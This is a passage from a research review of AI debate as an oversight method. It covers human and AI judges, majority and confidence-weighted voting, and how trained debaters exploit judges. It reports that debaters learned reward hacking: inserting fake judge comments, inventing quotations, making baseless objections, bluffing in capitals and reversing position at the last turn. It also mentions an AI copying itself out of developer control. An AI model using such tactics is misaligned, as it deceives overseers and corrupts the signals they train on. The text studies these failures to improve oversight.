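Carro and colleagues also gave their debates to eight AI models. The five commercial models, when no belief was planted in them, got between 85% and 93% of the questions right before reading anything, presumably because the facts were in their training data. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of significance, and the other three hardly changed. Of the three small open models, Gemma-3-4B did worst, falling from 72.3% to 47.5%.

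The small models mostly responded to the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. Whoever arranges the transcript for a judge like Llama therefore largely decides the debate. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect, at least in the runs that compared the two orders.

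To imitate mistaken people, the researchers also instructed the models to hold the right or the wrong general belief. Debate then made two models significantly more accurate, with Gemini 2.5 Pro going from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly more accurate when it had the right belief and less accurate when it had the wrong one. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told each model both to answer from its assigned viewpoint and to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that didn't change its answer may only have been following the first instruction.

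Rahman and colleagues got better results from AI judges that imitated the human participants. Plain GPT-4o was right in 69.8% of the COVID-19 debates, about as often as people were. When they told it to answer as a particular participant, with that person's age, politics and views on the pandemic, accuracy rose to 77.3%, and to 78.5% if the debaters knew these details too. It is unclear why imitating people made it more accurate than they were. The researchers also tested 184 claims about climate change, using only AI judges. A consultant improved the judges' accuracy when it was right and greatly reduced it when it was wrong, while debate gave steadier results. About 80% of these claims were true, so a judge could have scored about 80% by calling everything true.

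All this makes it hard to attribute the contrast between people and AI judges to a difference in their ability to follow a debate, because the people had a lot to learn from the debaters and the commercial models already knew most of the answers. When those models gave wrong answers, it was usually because someone had instructed them to.

### What a majority vote can do

Several weak judges may be better than one. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes, gives the conditions. Suppose each judge has the same chance $p$ of being right, independently of the others. A majority of three is right if exactly two of them are right or all three are, which has a probability of

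$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

If each judge is right 60% of the time, a panel of three is right 64.8% of the time and a panel of seven 71.0%. As the panel grows, its accuracy approaches 100%. But if each judge is right less than half the time, adding judges makes the panel less accurate. At 45% each, a panel of three is right 42.5% of the time and a panel of seven 39.2%, and a large enough panel would almost always be wrong.

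Judges who read the same transcript are not independent, since a good lie will fool many of them at once. Suppose that on 70% of questions the honest debater argues better and each judge has a 75% chance of being right, while on the other 30% the liar argues better and each judge has only a 25% chance. The average judge is right 60% of the time. Three judges reach only 63.8% and seven reach 67.2%. No panel can do better than 70%, because adding judges makes the wrong verdict more likely on the questions where the liar argues better.

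### Votes, and votes weighted by confidence

Carro and colleagues tested voting on data they already had by sorting 216 people from three of their conditions into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The majority answer was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. They then weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, so that one person who was 90% sure could outvote two who were 40% sure. With weighting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the highest final figure for human judges in the study. Both gains were significant.

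Voting accounts for only a small part of these gains. Across the three conditions that supplied the judges, individuals were right 48.5% of the time before the debate and 58.6% after it. By the jury theorem, panels of three independent judges with those accuracies would be right 47.7% and 62.8% of the time. The gain looks bigger for panels than for their members because voting lowers accuracy when it is below 50% and raises it when it is above 50%. It is more useful to compare panels with individuals after the debate, when the panels were about 4 points more accurate. This comparison is still rough because not everyone in the three conditions ended up in a group.

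The evidence for weighting votes by confidence is even weaker. Weighted voting produced the right answer in 47 of 72 groups, and plain voting did so in 45. The idea is reasonable because confident verdicts were more often right, but a difference of two groups is too small to show that weighting helps.

Who was on the panel made a much larger difference. Under plain voting, groups where most people started with the right general belief were correct 83.3% of the time after the debate, compared with 41.7% for groups where most started with the wrong one. A developer putting together a panel for a question nobody can answer wouldn't know which kind of group it had.

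### Letting the judges talk

Group discussion did not make judges more accurate. In one condition, 127 people read a debate, gave an answer, and then joined a chat room in groups of two to four for three to ten minutes, where a coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the chat and 62.2% after it, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. If these judges' probabilities were used as rewards, discussion would have made the rewards more extreme but no more accurate.

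Another 105 people each had a discussion with two AI models, one arguing for each statement. Carro and colleagues did not tell them what they were talking to. Their accuracy did not change significantly (54.3% before, 57.1% after), and their confidence again rose by 5 points.

The evidence on diversity comes only from AI panels. When seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with right and wrong beliefs planted in nearly equal numbers, discussed a debate, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In panels of seven drawn from five different models, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the panels of three identical models, judges in the minority were about three times as likely to switch sides as judges in the majority, and those who switched more often gave up the right answer than the wrong one. Requiring a unanimous decision made this worse, cutting the panel's accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

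That fits the usual view that a crowd is wise only if its members make different mistakes. But the mixed panels also had varied personas, which differed in religion, politics and so on, so the benefit may have come from either source. Carro and colleagues did not test mixed panels that voted without talking. Going from three judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy in any of their setups. For human panels, the safest reading is that members should vote separately, and that discussion has not yet been shown to be worth the time it takes.

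Bridgers and colleagues suggest keeping human and AI raters separate as well, and relying on whichever is likely to be better at a given case, perhaps judging by confidence. The chats with AI models show a problem with this use of confidence. People were more confident in the group that was more often right, but the models with a planted false belief reported confidence above 84 at every stage and were right in at most a third of cases. Relying on the more confident party would often have meant relying on the model.

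### Choosing and training judges

If a panel's membership matters this much, it would help to know who judges well. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and Askell asked psychologists and other social scientists to find out. They thought debate might amplify a judge's existing tendencies. It would reduce bias in a judge who is willing to drop a bias once someone points it out, and increase it in one who welcomes any argument for that bias. This would produce the threshold of ability described in the 2018 proposal. They called the idea only an intuition, and added that the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges would often fall short.

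Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges", and their model for this research programme was forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project found amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed better for years. These "superforecasters" improved with practice and did better still in teams. Forecasters in general who took a short course in probability still made better predictions a year or two later.

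Judges of questions that nobody can answer are harder to score than forecasters, whose predictions can be checked against what happens. Irving and Askell therefore wanted ways to pick judges without an answer key, such as comparing their verdicts with those of other judges or of people who had longer to think. Khan and colleagues later did something similar when they kept the judges who agreed most with the others. Selecting for agreement seems safe if most judges are usually right, but it could have favoured the common mistake on the technology questions, where more than half of the people who went on to read a debate were wrong beforehand.

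The alternative is to test judges on questions with known answers and hope that the skill carries over to the rest. Irving and Askell listed this as an open question, noting that expertise often doesn't transfer between fields but that skill at evaluating arguments might transfer. Existing experiments don't show whether training works either. Khan and colleagues trained all their judges, so we can't tell how much the training contributed to the judges' 88% accuracy. An experiment that randomly assigned some judges to training would show whether it helps.

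Some mistakes call for letting the judge ask questions rather than finding a better judge. Irving and Askell held an informal debate about a question in theoretical computer science, and the layperson following it picked the liar after misunderstanding the question. The misunderstanding would have been easy to correct, but the honest debater didn't notice it. In the next debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout. Khan and colleagues found no benefit from letting judges ask questions, but their debates were about plain questions on a story, and judges are more likely to misunderstand a technical question.

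*Cognitive Science* (2025), a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), raises many of the same problems. AISI asks whether pooling several people's verdicts improves training, whether people should talk before they rate, and whether giving them more time to think is worth having fewer verdicts to train on. It also suggests that developers could discount a judge's less confident verdicts, or discount judges whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. Carro and colleagues tried the first approach. The second requires a record of each person's earlier verdicts, so it can't be used with people who judge only once. AISI also calls for human trials of cross-examination and of prover-estimator debate.

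The most general statement of the problem comes from Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem* (May 2026). They argue that developers depend on human judgments at every stage of training and oversight, but that researchers have hardly studied how those judgments behave. They name five bottlenecks:

- biased judgment that shifts with context
- values that people dispute
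- limited attention
- difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise
- checking that goes no further than the checker's expertise

The experiments on COVID-19 and new technologies deal mainly with the first and the last.

Psychology also gives a reason to be careful with those experiments. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, mentions anchoring, in which an initial number pulls later estimates towards it. Both sets of judges had to give an answer and a confidence level before reading any of the debate. That may have made them reluctant to change either one, in which case debate would help more with people who had not already taken a position. Comparing these judges with a group that answered only after the debate would show how much difference the initial answer makes.

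A good judge must also be able to resist practiced debaters. Irving and Askell warned that honesty could win in an experiment with randomly chosen debaters, then lose once debaters had learned to lie well. Neither GPT-4o nor Claude Opus 4.5 was trained against its human judges, so the accuracy figures in both experiments describe judges facing debaters that had not had the chance to learn the judges' weaknesses.

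## What debaters learn when the verdict is their reward

Training gives debaters thousands of chances to discover what a judge gets wrong. It reinforces arguments that win, whether they won because they were true or because the judge made a mistake. Researchers call it judge hacking when a debater wins by exploiting the judge's systematic mistakes.

### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose a judge picks the wrong winner in 20% of debates, entirely at random. A debater with the right answer wins 80% of the time and one with the wrong answer wins 20%. If the error rate is $e$, the gap in average reward is

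$$(1-e) - e = 1-2e,$$

so being right pays better as long as $e$ is below one half. The errors make training slower, because it takes more debates for the gap to show through the noise. For the measured gap to be twice its standard error, training needs about 4 debates of each kind when the judge errs 20% of the time, and about 48 when the judge errs 40% of the time. Lechner and colleagues' result that a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes concerned worst-case problems, not errors that fall at random.

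Suppose the judge has a particular weakness. A false argument normally wins 20% of the time, but 90% of the time if it cites an impressive theorem that doesn't exist. At first, the debater invents a theorem in only 1% of its false arguments, so the judge accepts about 21% of them. If each round of training adjusts the debater's use of each kind of argument in proportion to its win rate, invented theorems appear in 48% of false arguments after three rounds and 95% after five. By then the judge accepts 86% of false arguments. The judge has not become any worse at judging, but the debater's arguments have changed, so the judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to accuracy afterward.

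Asking more people averages out random errors but not shared ones, so *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* requires an oversight method to stay safe even when people are systematically wrong.

Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. Recursion gives a dishonest debater more opportunities to find such errors. In Carro and colleagues' summary, the paper treats the worst case as crucial, meaning that the judge has to be reliable on any claim an adversary could steer the debate to.

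It is not enough for a judge to be accurate on average. Suppose a judge is right about 99% of small claims, and a dishonest debater can steer the debate to any one of 100. If the judge's errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that the judge is wrong about at least one of those claims. The opponent also influences where the debate goes, so the dishonest debater won't always reach such a claim, but the risk can still be far above the judge's 1% average error rate.

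Voudouris, Witte and Akata propose a jury whose members make different mistakes, and they predict that it will fail where the members share a bias. They leave open how to use jurors' confidence, how diverse a jury should be, whether jurors should deliberate, and whether to mix people with AI models. Carro and colleagues got some early answers by testing panels, but their debaters argued for fixed statements and could not search for the panel's weak points. Debaters that train against a jury will learn whatever fools most of its members, so a diverse jury leaves fewer errors to exploit but still rewards debaters for finding them.

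### Early evidence from reading comprehension

In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues showed for the first time that training debaters could make a judge more accurate. Their debaters argued about QuALITY stories that the AI judge could not see. The judge had learned from human verdicts in studies by Michael and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues. The two sides spoke simultaneously and gave two speeches each.

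During training, the debater's estimated win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, although the debaters' reward depended only on persuading the judge. A model trained as a consultant also went from persuading the judge 36% of the time to about half the time, but the judge became no more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultant quoted fewer, and 98% of the quoted material in the consultant's second speech repeated its first. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the arguments to a different judge, GPT-4o. Versions of the debater that did well with one judge also did well with the other (a correlation of 0.98), but for the consultant the correlation was only 0.51. An argument that persuades only the judge its model was trained with is probably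 exploiting a quirk of that judge, so the consultant seems to have done more judge hacking than the debater.

The debaters' rebuttals probably contributed little to this. The judge was right in 77% of debates, and in 75% of cases where it read side-by-side arguments from two consultants who had never seen each other's. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that repetition and unsupported claims look weak next to a better-supported case, which discourages debaters from using them.

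The models were small and argued about stories they could quote from. The experiment also forced one debater to defend the wrong answer. More recent studies let the first debater choose its own answer and measure whether training improves that answer.

### A critic that attacks every answer

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its experiments with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained models on competition mathematics. Two copies of a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters played Alice, who proposed a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. A weaker Llama model with 8 billion parameters decided whether to accept the solution. In the longer version of the game, Alice replied to the criticism and Bob gave the final response.

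Bob could win only if the judge rejected the solution, so he had no reason to admit when one was correct. He learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not he had found an error. In the longer game he also learned to agree with Alice at first and then denounce her solution in his last turn, when she could no longer answer.

This misled the weak judge. After about 50 steps of training on the longer game, its verdicts matched the truth much less often, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. When another copy of the Qwen model was the judge, the same thing happened more slowly and to a lesser degree.

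Alice's solutions still improved, which was possible because her training compared eight attempts at the same problem and reinforced those with above-average rewards. Suppose, with invented figures, that the judge initially accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. After Bob learns to attack everything, it accepts 30% and 5%. If nine solutions in ten are correct, the judge's accuracy has fallen from 87% to about 37%. But a correct solution still earns 0.25 more than a wrong one on average, so Alice does better by being correct. This gap was 0.50 before, so she now learns more slowly, and she would learn nothing if Bob closed it completely. If the judge had instead become equally harsher towards all solutions, her learning would not have changed, because the group's average would have fallen by the same amount as each reward.

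With the weak judge, Alice's solutions improved more in debate than when she trained to persuade the judge with no critic. With the stronger judge, the two methods gave similar results. This comparison is tentative because each result came from a single training run and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the no-critic prompts. The judge hacking is better established because it appeared with both judges and was clear from the transcripts.

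### A critic with a word limit

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by Google DeepMind in August 2026, describes a similar game in which the judge remained much more reliable. One model, comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both Alice and Bob. The problems were like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved about two-thirds of the problems on its own. Alice's reward was her share of the judge's eight votes. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

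They also trained Alice without a critic and, to see how much was achievable, trained her directly on the correct answers. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% with the correct answers. The critic therefore closed 45% of the gap between the other two methods.

Two percentage points is a small gain, but the difference grew after the peak. Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. A developer with no answer key would see only the rising reward and could not tell when to stop training. With a critic, her accuracy stayed close to its peak through much more training.

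The judge also distinguished correct answers from wrong ones more steadily with a critic. The researchers measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if the judge accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, and 0 if its verdicts are unrelated to correctness. Unlike accuracy, it stays close to 0 for a judge that endorses almost every answer, right or wrong. The coefficient declined steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one.

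Without Bob as a critic, Alice learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob into her solutions. She did this in about 90% of solutions by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the judge began repeating Alice's steps and accepting her assumptions. With Bob as a critic, Alice didn't learn to fake comments, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

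Bob behaved less well. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem's numbers had to be real or could be complex. He conceded often early in training but rarely by the end. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, while another told him to make the strongest case against every solution. After training he behaved the same way under both, because the reward had overridden the instructions.

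The experiment worked only because the researchers limited Bob's criticism to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and reduced his reward in proportion to any excess. In early runs without a limit, his criticisms grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Alice's accuracy also collapsed in those runs, according to Google DeepMind's post announcing *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Even under the limit, Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge had to reject solutions for flaws he called catastrophic and irrefutable.

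### When the judge is weaker or harder to persuade

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its assessment to fewer than fifty words. Bob began inventing quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply made the weakened judge more reliable and brought her accuracy almost back to the level she reached with the normal judge and no reply. She also adopted Bob's use of capital letters and made accusations against him. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, which Bob had misled less badly, a reply showed no benefit.

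In another test, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* used the correct answers to train Bob, who quickly learned to classify Alice's solutions as correct or incorrect. But when the researchers rewarded him for persuading the judge of the true verdict, he improved very slowly, possibly because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent. This is a problem for any judging rule that relies on debaters to expose errors, because a debater can recognize an error and still fail to convince the judge.

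The researchers also instructed Alice to give wrong answers, to see whether training would overcome the instruction. Her accuracy started much lower, but correct solutions earned her more reward, and she eventually reached a similar peak and solved problems normally. When they told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, however, training didn't stop him from inventing errors, because false accusations still earned him reward. Instructing a model to behave badly is also a much milder test of training than starting with a model that has already learned to do so.

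Without a critic, the judge was fooled by Alice faster when it compared two solutions than when it assessed one. This fits Tripathi and colleagues' finding that comparisons make AI judges easier to distract, though here the distraction grew as Alice trained.

### Selecting arguments instead of training debaters

Training runs are expensive, and when two debaters learn at once it is hard to tell which one caused a change. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, used best-of-$n$ selection instead of training. They had a model write many arguments and kept those that did best with the judge. This imitates how training makes winning arguments more common, but it leaves the model unchanged.

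For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. Each question took over 50,000 calls to the model and cost about $500. A Qwen model then estimated the probability that each solution was correct, given the exchange about it. To imitate a trained Alice, the researchers usually drew ten solutions and kept the one with the highest probability. To imitate a trained Bob, they kept the criticism that lowered the probability most. This let them strengthen one debater without changing the other.

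On programming questions with no critic, selecting Alice's solutions more strongly for the judge's approval made them win more often but be correct less often, which is judge hacking. On visual puzzles, the same procedure made her about 20 percentage points more accurate, so this kind of selection is not always harmful. Adding an ordinary criticism reduced judge hacking on programming questions and formal proofs. Adding a reply from Alice raised accuracy further on programming questions and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

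Extra rounds also add text, which might help by itself. Arcadia Alignment checked this by letting Alice think for as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on programming questions and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on proofs.

Strengthening Bob made no clear difference. The judge was almost as accurate after seeing an ordinary criticism as after seeing the most damaging of ten. In a follow-up, averaging the judge's estimates over several ordinary criticisms helped considerably, while choosing the harshest one added very little in most settings. Much of debate's benefit in these tests may therefore have come from giving the judge several chances to notice an error, and little from having an opponent who was trying to win.

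The experiment may have been too small to show what a stronger critic can do. The main results covered 28 questions, and the uncertainty grew as the researchers selected more strongly. The best of ten solutions is also much less optimised than one produced by a long training run. Selecting arguments separately for each question cannot reveal a trick that a model gradually learns to use on all of them.

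This may explain why *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* suggests that a critic does need training. In its training runs, a critic that did not train alongside Alice gave results no better than having no critic. Alice may have learned to get past a critic that never changed, which she cannot do when researchers only select from her existing solutions. But those runs were preliminary, so it is still unclear whether a critic needs training.

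One of the programming questions shows how a critic can win with a mistaken argument. A marker starts at the centre of a star-shaped network and repeatedly moves to a random neighbouring point. The task is to calculate the average number of moves needed to visit every point. Alice's formula was wrong. In one criticism, the critic failed to find a case where the formula gave the wrong answer, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. In another, the critic tried a star with two arms of one point each, for which the formula gives 6. The critic said the true answer was 4, although it is 5, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

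The correct answer is 5. The marker needs one move to reach the first outer point, one to return and an average of three more to reach the other. The critic was right that the formula failed but gave the wrong value. The judge reached the right verdict after reading a false calculation, so rewarding a debater for that verdict would also reward the miscalculation.

### Why judge hacking grew in one experiment and not in another

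The table compares the four studies. All of them used AI judges.

| | Arnesen and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Questions about hidden stories | Competition mathematics | Harder competition mathematics | Programming, puzzles and formal proofs |
| Method | Training | Training | Training | Selection |
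| Last word | Neither side | Critic | Critic in the main runs | Critic, or Alice if she replied |
| Judge | More accurate | Rejected more correct answers | Stayed reliable much longer than without a critic | Less misled on programming and proofs when a critic took part |
| Alice's answers | Sides assigned | Improved | Improved, then held steady | Improved with a critic, with mixed results from a reply |

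The two mathematics experiments agree more than their results suggest. Google DeepMind's critic also came to dominate the game when length was unrestricted, and the researchers regard judge hacking as the likely default outcome of debate training. The clearest reason the results differ is therefore Google DeepMind's 150-word limit. Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens, or about 550 words, for each piece of writing.

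The judges' abilities also mattered. Google DeepMind's normal judge worked through each solution step by step. When the researchers prevented this, the critic bluffed more and the judge was easier to mislead, even though the word limit still applied. Wells and colleagues found that a stronger judge gave in more slowly.

The difficulty of the problems probably contributed too. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out that the model in the other experiment could solve most of its problems before training. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic can win at most 10% of debates by finding real errors, and has to defeat correct solutions to win more. In Google DeepMind's experiment, a quarter to a third of solutions were wrong, so a critic could win much more often by finding real errors. No experiment has varied only the difficulty, so the size of this effect is unknown.

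The critic had the last word in both experiments, so having it does not explain the difference. It did shape the tactics, since Bob's late reversals worked only because Alice had no turn left to answer them.

### What to put in a judging standard

Developers might not mind if Bob argues dishonestly. In the post announcing *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's researchers say they keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a lawyer who must make the strongest case whatever the facts, and accept that he may lie if this makes Alice's answers better.

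There are two reasons to restrain Bob anyway. First, if false objections defeat correct answers often enough, Alice no longer gains from being correct. Second, one model plays both roles, so the model that developers release as Alice has also spent half its training as Bob. None of the experiments tested whether bluffing carried over to other tasks.

A length limit is the easiest rule to enforce, because a program can count words and deduct points without asking the judge. It also has the best evidence, since Google DeepMind's training failed without one. However, a limit may not leave a critic enough room to explain a subtle error. OpenAI's human debaters had this problem with a limit of 250 characters, which made honest debaters ambiguous too. Google DeepMind limited only what the judge saw, so Bob could still reason privately for as long as he wanted and search thoroughly for errors. The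 right limit probably depends on the judge and the subject. At 150 words, Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the debate, though Alice's accuracy held up.

After seeing the late reversals, Wells and colleagues suggested simultaneous closing statements, which would take away the critic's last word. These alone would not stop the reversals, because Bob could still agree with Alice until the closing statements and then denounce her solution when she could no longer answer. The standard would also have to forbid new objections in closing statements, as the world debating championship does for its last opposition speaker, or tell the judge to give such objections little weight. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters spoke simultaneously throughout and made the judge more accurate, but the researchers didn't compare speaking simultaneously with taking turns.

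Alice could have the last word instead, but this shifts the advantage to her. It helped the weakened judge in Google DeepMind's experiment but did harm in Arcadia Alignment's experiment with formal proofs. Letting Alice speak last seems most useful when the critic has too much influence over the judge.

The hardest rule to design is a penalty for baseless objections. Wells and colleagues suggested a large penalty when Alice can identify a criticism as spurious. But Alice would have an incentive to call all criticism spurious, so in most debates the judge would have to check her claims.

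Suppose Bob gets 1 point for a successful objection, loses $c$ points for one the judge recognises as baseless, and gets nothing if he concedes. A baseless objection fools the judge with probability $p$, so on average it earns him

$$p - (1-p)c.$$

If a baseless objection succeeds 30% of the time and earns 1 when it does, any penalty above 0.43 for failing makes it lose on average. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of sound objections and rejects the other 20% as baseless. With a penalty of 1, a sound objection earns 0.60 on average and a baseless one loses 0.40, so Bob does best by raising only sound ones.

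If Bob then learns to fool the judge 90% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 9 to deter his baseless objections. But any penalty above 4 also deters his sound ones, so a penalty that large would stop him from objecting at all. A penalty can deter baseless objections without deterring sound ones only while the judge accepts sound ones more often, so it no longer helps once the critic has learned to fool the judge.

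The standard also has to define "baseless." The critic who said the answer was 4 had miscalculated, and would have lost points under a strict rule against falsehoods despite exposing a wrong solution. A better rule would penalise an objection only if the flaw it alleges doesn't exist, and ignore mistakes in the explanation that don't affect whether the flaw is real. The judge would then also have to decide which mistakes matter, and a weak judge may not be able to.

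Telling critics to be honest does not replace any of these rules, since Bob behaved the same way under two sets of instructions. In Google DeepMind's early runs, letting the judge declare a draw did not help either, and the results were about as good as training without a critic, or worse.

### What changes when the judge is a person

Debaters are rewarded for winning the verdict, whoever the judge is. If people systematically favour some kind of bad argument, training on their verdicts will make that argument more common. OpenAI's human debaters found some of these weaknesses just by trying to win, using ambiguous words and misleading ways of breaking down a problem.

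Some of the tricks would probably work on people. The lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study preferred longer answers, so a critic trained on their verdicts would be rewarded for writing more. But few people would believe a solution that contained a note written to look like their own verdict. People may also recognize bold type and capital letters as tricks sooner than a small AI model does. Debaters could then learn to write calm, detailed falsehoods, which would be harder to spot in an audit.

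Nobody in these studies trained debaters on live human verdicts, and the number of verdicts needed makes it impractical. Wells and colleagues ran 512 debates in each training step. At that rate, a run of 100 steps needs 51,200 verdicts, and at ten minutes each, people would spend more than 8,500 hours judging. One shortcut is to train an AI judge to imitate people, as Arnesen and colleagues did, but debaters can then exploit any mistakes the AI judge has copied from people, as well as mistakes no person would make.

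Google DeepMind's researchers expect AI models to give the verdicts in future training. In the post announcing *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, they give people the job of writing the debate's rules, auditing the results and revising the rules. The audits would need to catch judge hacking that the reward doesn't reveal. The researchers could detect this hacking in mathematics because they had the answers, but they expect persuasive falsehoods to be much harder to recognise on questions without a clear right answer.

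The three rules have not been tested on people judging debaters that have learned to win. Carro and colleagues gave human judges debates with simultaneous speeches, because earlier work had found that a judge can favour whoever speaks second, and limited turns to 100 words to hold people's attention. But every debate in the study had both features and the debaters had no training against a judge, so the results don't show whether either feature protects people.

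Researchers could run a first experiment without training anything on human verdicts. They could take debates on the same questions from before and after training against an AI judge and show them to people who don't know which are which. If people judged the later debates less accurately, the tricks debaters learned against the AI judge would also work on people. Repeating the test with debaters trained under each rule would show which rules protect human judges too.

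## Comparing debate with simpler ways of judging

A debate takes more effort than having the judge read an answer and decide, so it is worth holding only if it works better. It improves oversight if it rewards true answers over false ones by a wider margin than a simpler method would. Most comparisons have used AI judges and debaters that were not trained for debate. Their results may not show how well debate works with human judges, since debate helped people more reliably than it helped AI models in Carro and colleagues' study.

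### Four scores for the same judge

Suppose Alice gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and two judges decide which to accept. One judge accepts nearly everything, and the other is strict.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 882 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 95 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 88.7% | 80.0% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
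| Matthews correlation | 0.06 | 0.41 |
| Reward gap | 0.03 | 0.60 |

The lenient judge scores higher on accuracy, as did the judge who endorsed everything. But if Alice receives a reward of 1 for each accepted answer, she averages 0.98 for right answers and 0.95 for wrong ones. Training would need about 300 answers of each kind for the difference to reach twice its standard error, compared with about four under the strict judge.

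Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compare methods by the reward gap between honest and dishonest arguments. When the only verdicts are "accept" and "reject," this gap is the difference between their acceptance rates.

Macro-F1 gives right and wrong answers equal weight, however many there are of each. The F1 score for right answers combines precision $P$, the share of accepted answers that were right, with recall $R$, the share of right answers that the judge accepted:

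$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The lenient judge's F1 score for right answers is 0.94. The F1 score for wrong answers is calculated the same way, using rejections. The lenient judge rejects only 23 answers, including just 5 of the 100 wrong ones, so its score is 0.08. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores.

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between the verdict and the truth. If $g$ is the reward gap, $c$ the share of answers that are right and $a$ the share the judge accepts, it equals

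$$g\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{a(1-a)}}.$$

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* uses it because it reveals when a judge has become either too harsh or too lenient.

These measures can give different results even for judges who are only guessing. Suppose half the answers are right, and one judge accepts half of them at random while another accepts 90% at random. Their macro-F1 scores are 0.50 and 0.40, but the reward gap and the Matthews correlation are zero for both. This matters when comparing debate with consultancy, because a lone consultant tends to make judges accept more answers. Debate can then score higher on macro-F1 just because its verdicts are more evenly split.

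The Matthews correlation can change even if the judge treats right and wrong answers exactly as before. The strict judge would score 0.60 if half of Alice's answers were right, compared with 0.41 when 90% are. A fall in the correlation during training could therefore be partly due to better answers. The reward gap avoids both problems, but it is still an average. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest also looking at the questions with the worst gaps, because a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could let an AI copy itself out of its developer's control.

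### How the comparison changes the result

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues measured the reward gap on 100 school mathematics problems. GPT-4o-mini was the judge, and stronger models, some with a calculator, argued for a right or a wrong answer. On a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap, debate scored between 0.68 and 0.71, depending on the version, and consultancy scored between 0.14 and 0.18. The gap was 0.61 when the judge read one argument and asked no questions.

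A judge who ignored the AI models and worked out a probability alone scored 0.62, so debate widened the gap by only 10% to 15% over having no help. Debate looks about four times as good as consultancy mostly because consultancy did so badly. The consultant seems to have used the judge's questions as chances to persuade the judge, since a single argument without questions did far less harm.

Using the reward gap makes the unaided judge a meaningful comparison even for training, where it corresponds to rewarding an AI for giving whatever answer the judge already believes. Comparing methods by accuracy instead requires an assumption about how often the AI argues for the wrong answer. Accuracy does work for comparisons within one kind of debate, in which identical debaters speak simultaneously and one always defends the truth, because the judge's probability for the truth then determines the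 reward gap.

The reward gap also has a weakness, because researchers measure it by telling a model to lie. If the model lies badly, perhaps because its developers trained it to be honest, the gap will look wider than it would with a model that lies well.

### With and without hidden text

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues made a much broader comparison, using models that are now several generations old. They took 128 questions from each of nine tests and had Gemini 1.5 Pro play the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. Debate beat ordinary consultancy on every kind of task.

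In three of the tests, the debates were about a text that only the debaters could see. On these tests, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, was more accurate after a debate than with neither the debate nor the text. All the judges were most accurate when they could read the text themselves. A developer who can show the judge the evidence should therefore do that before organising a debate.

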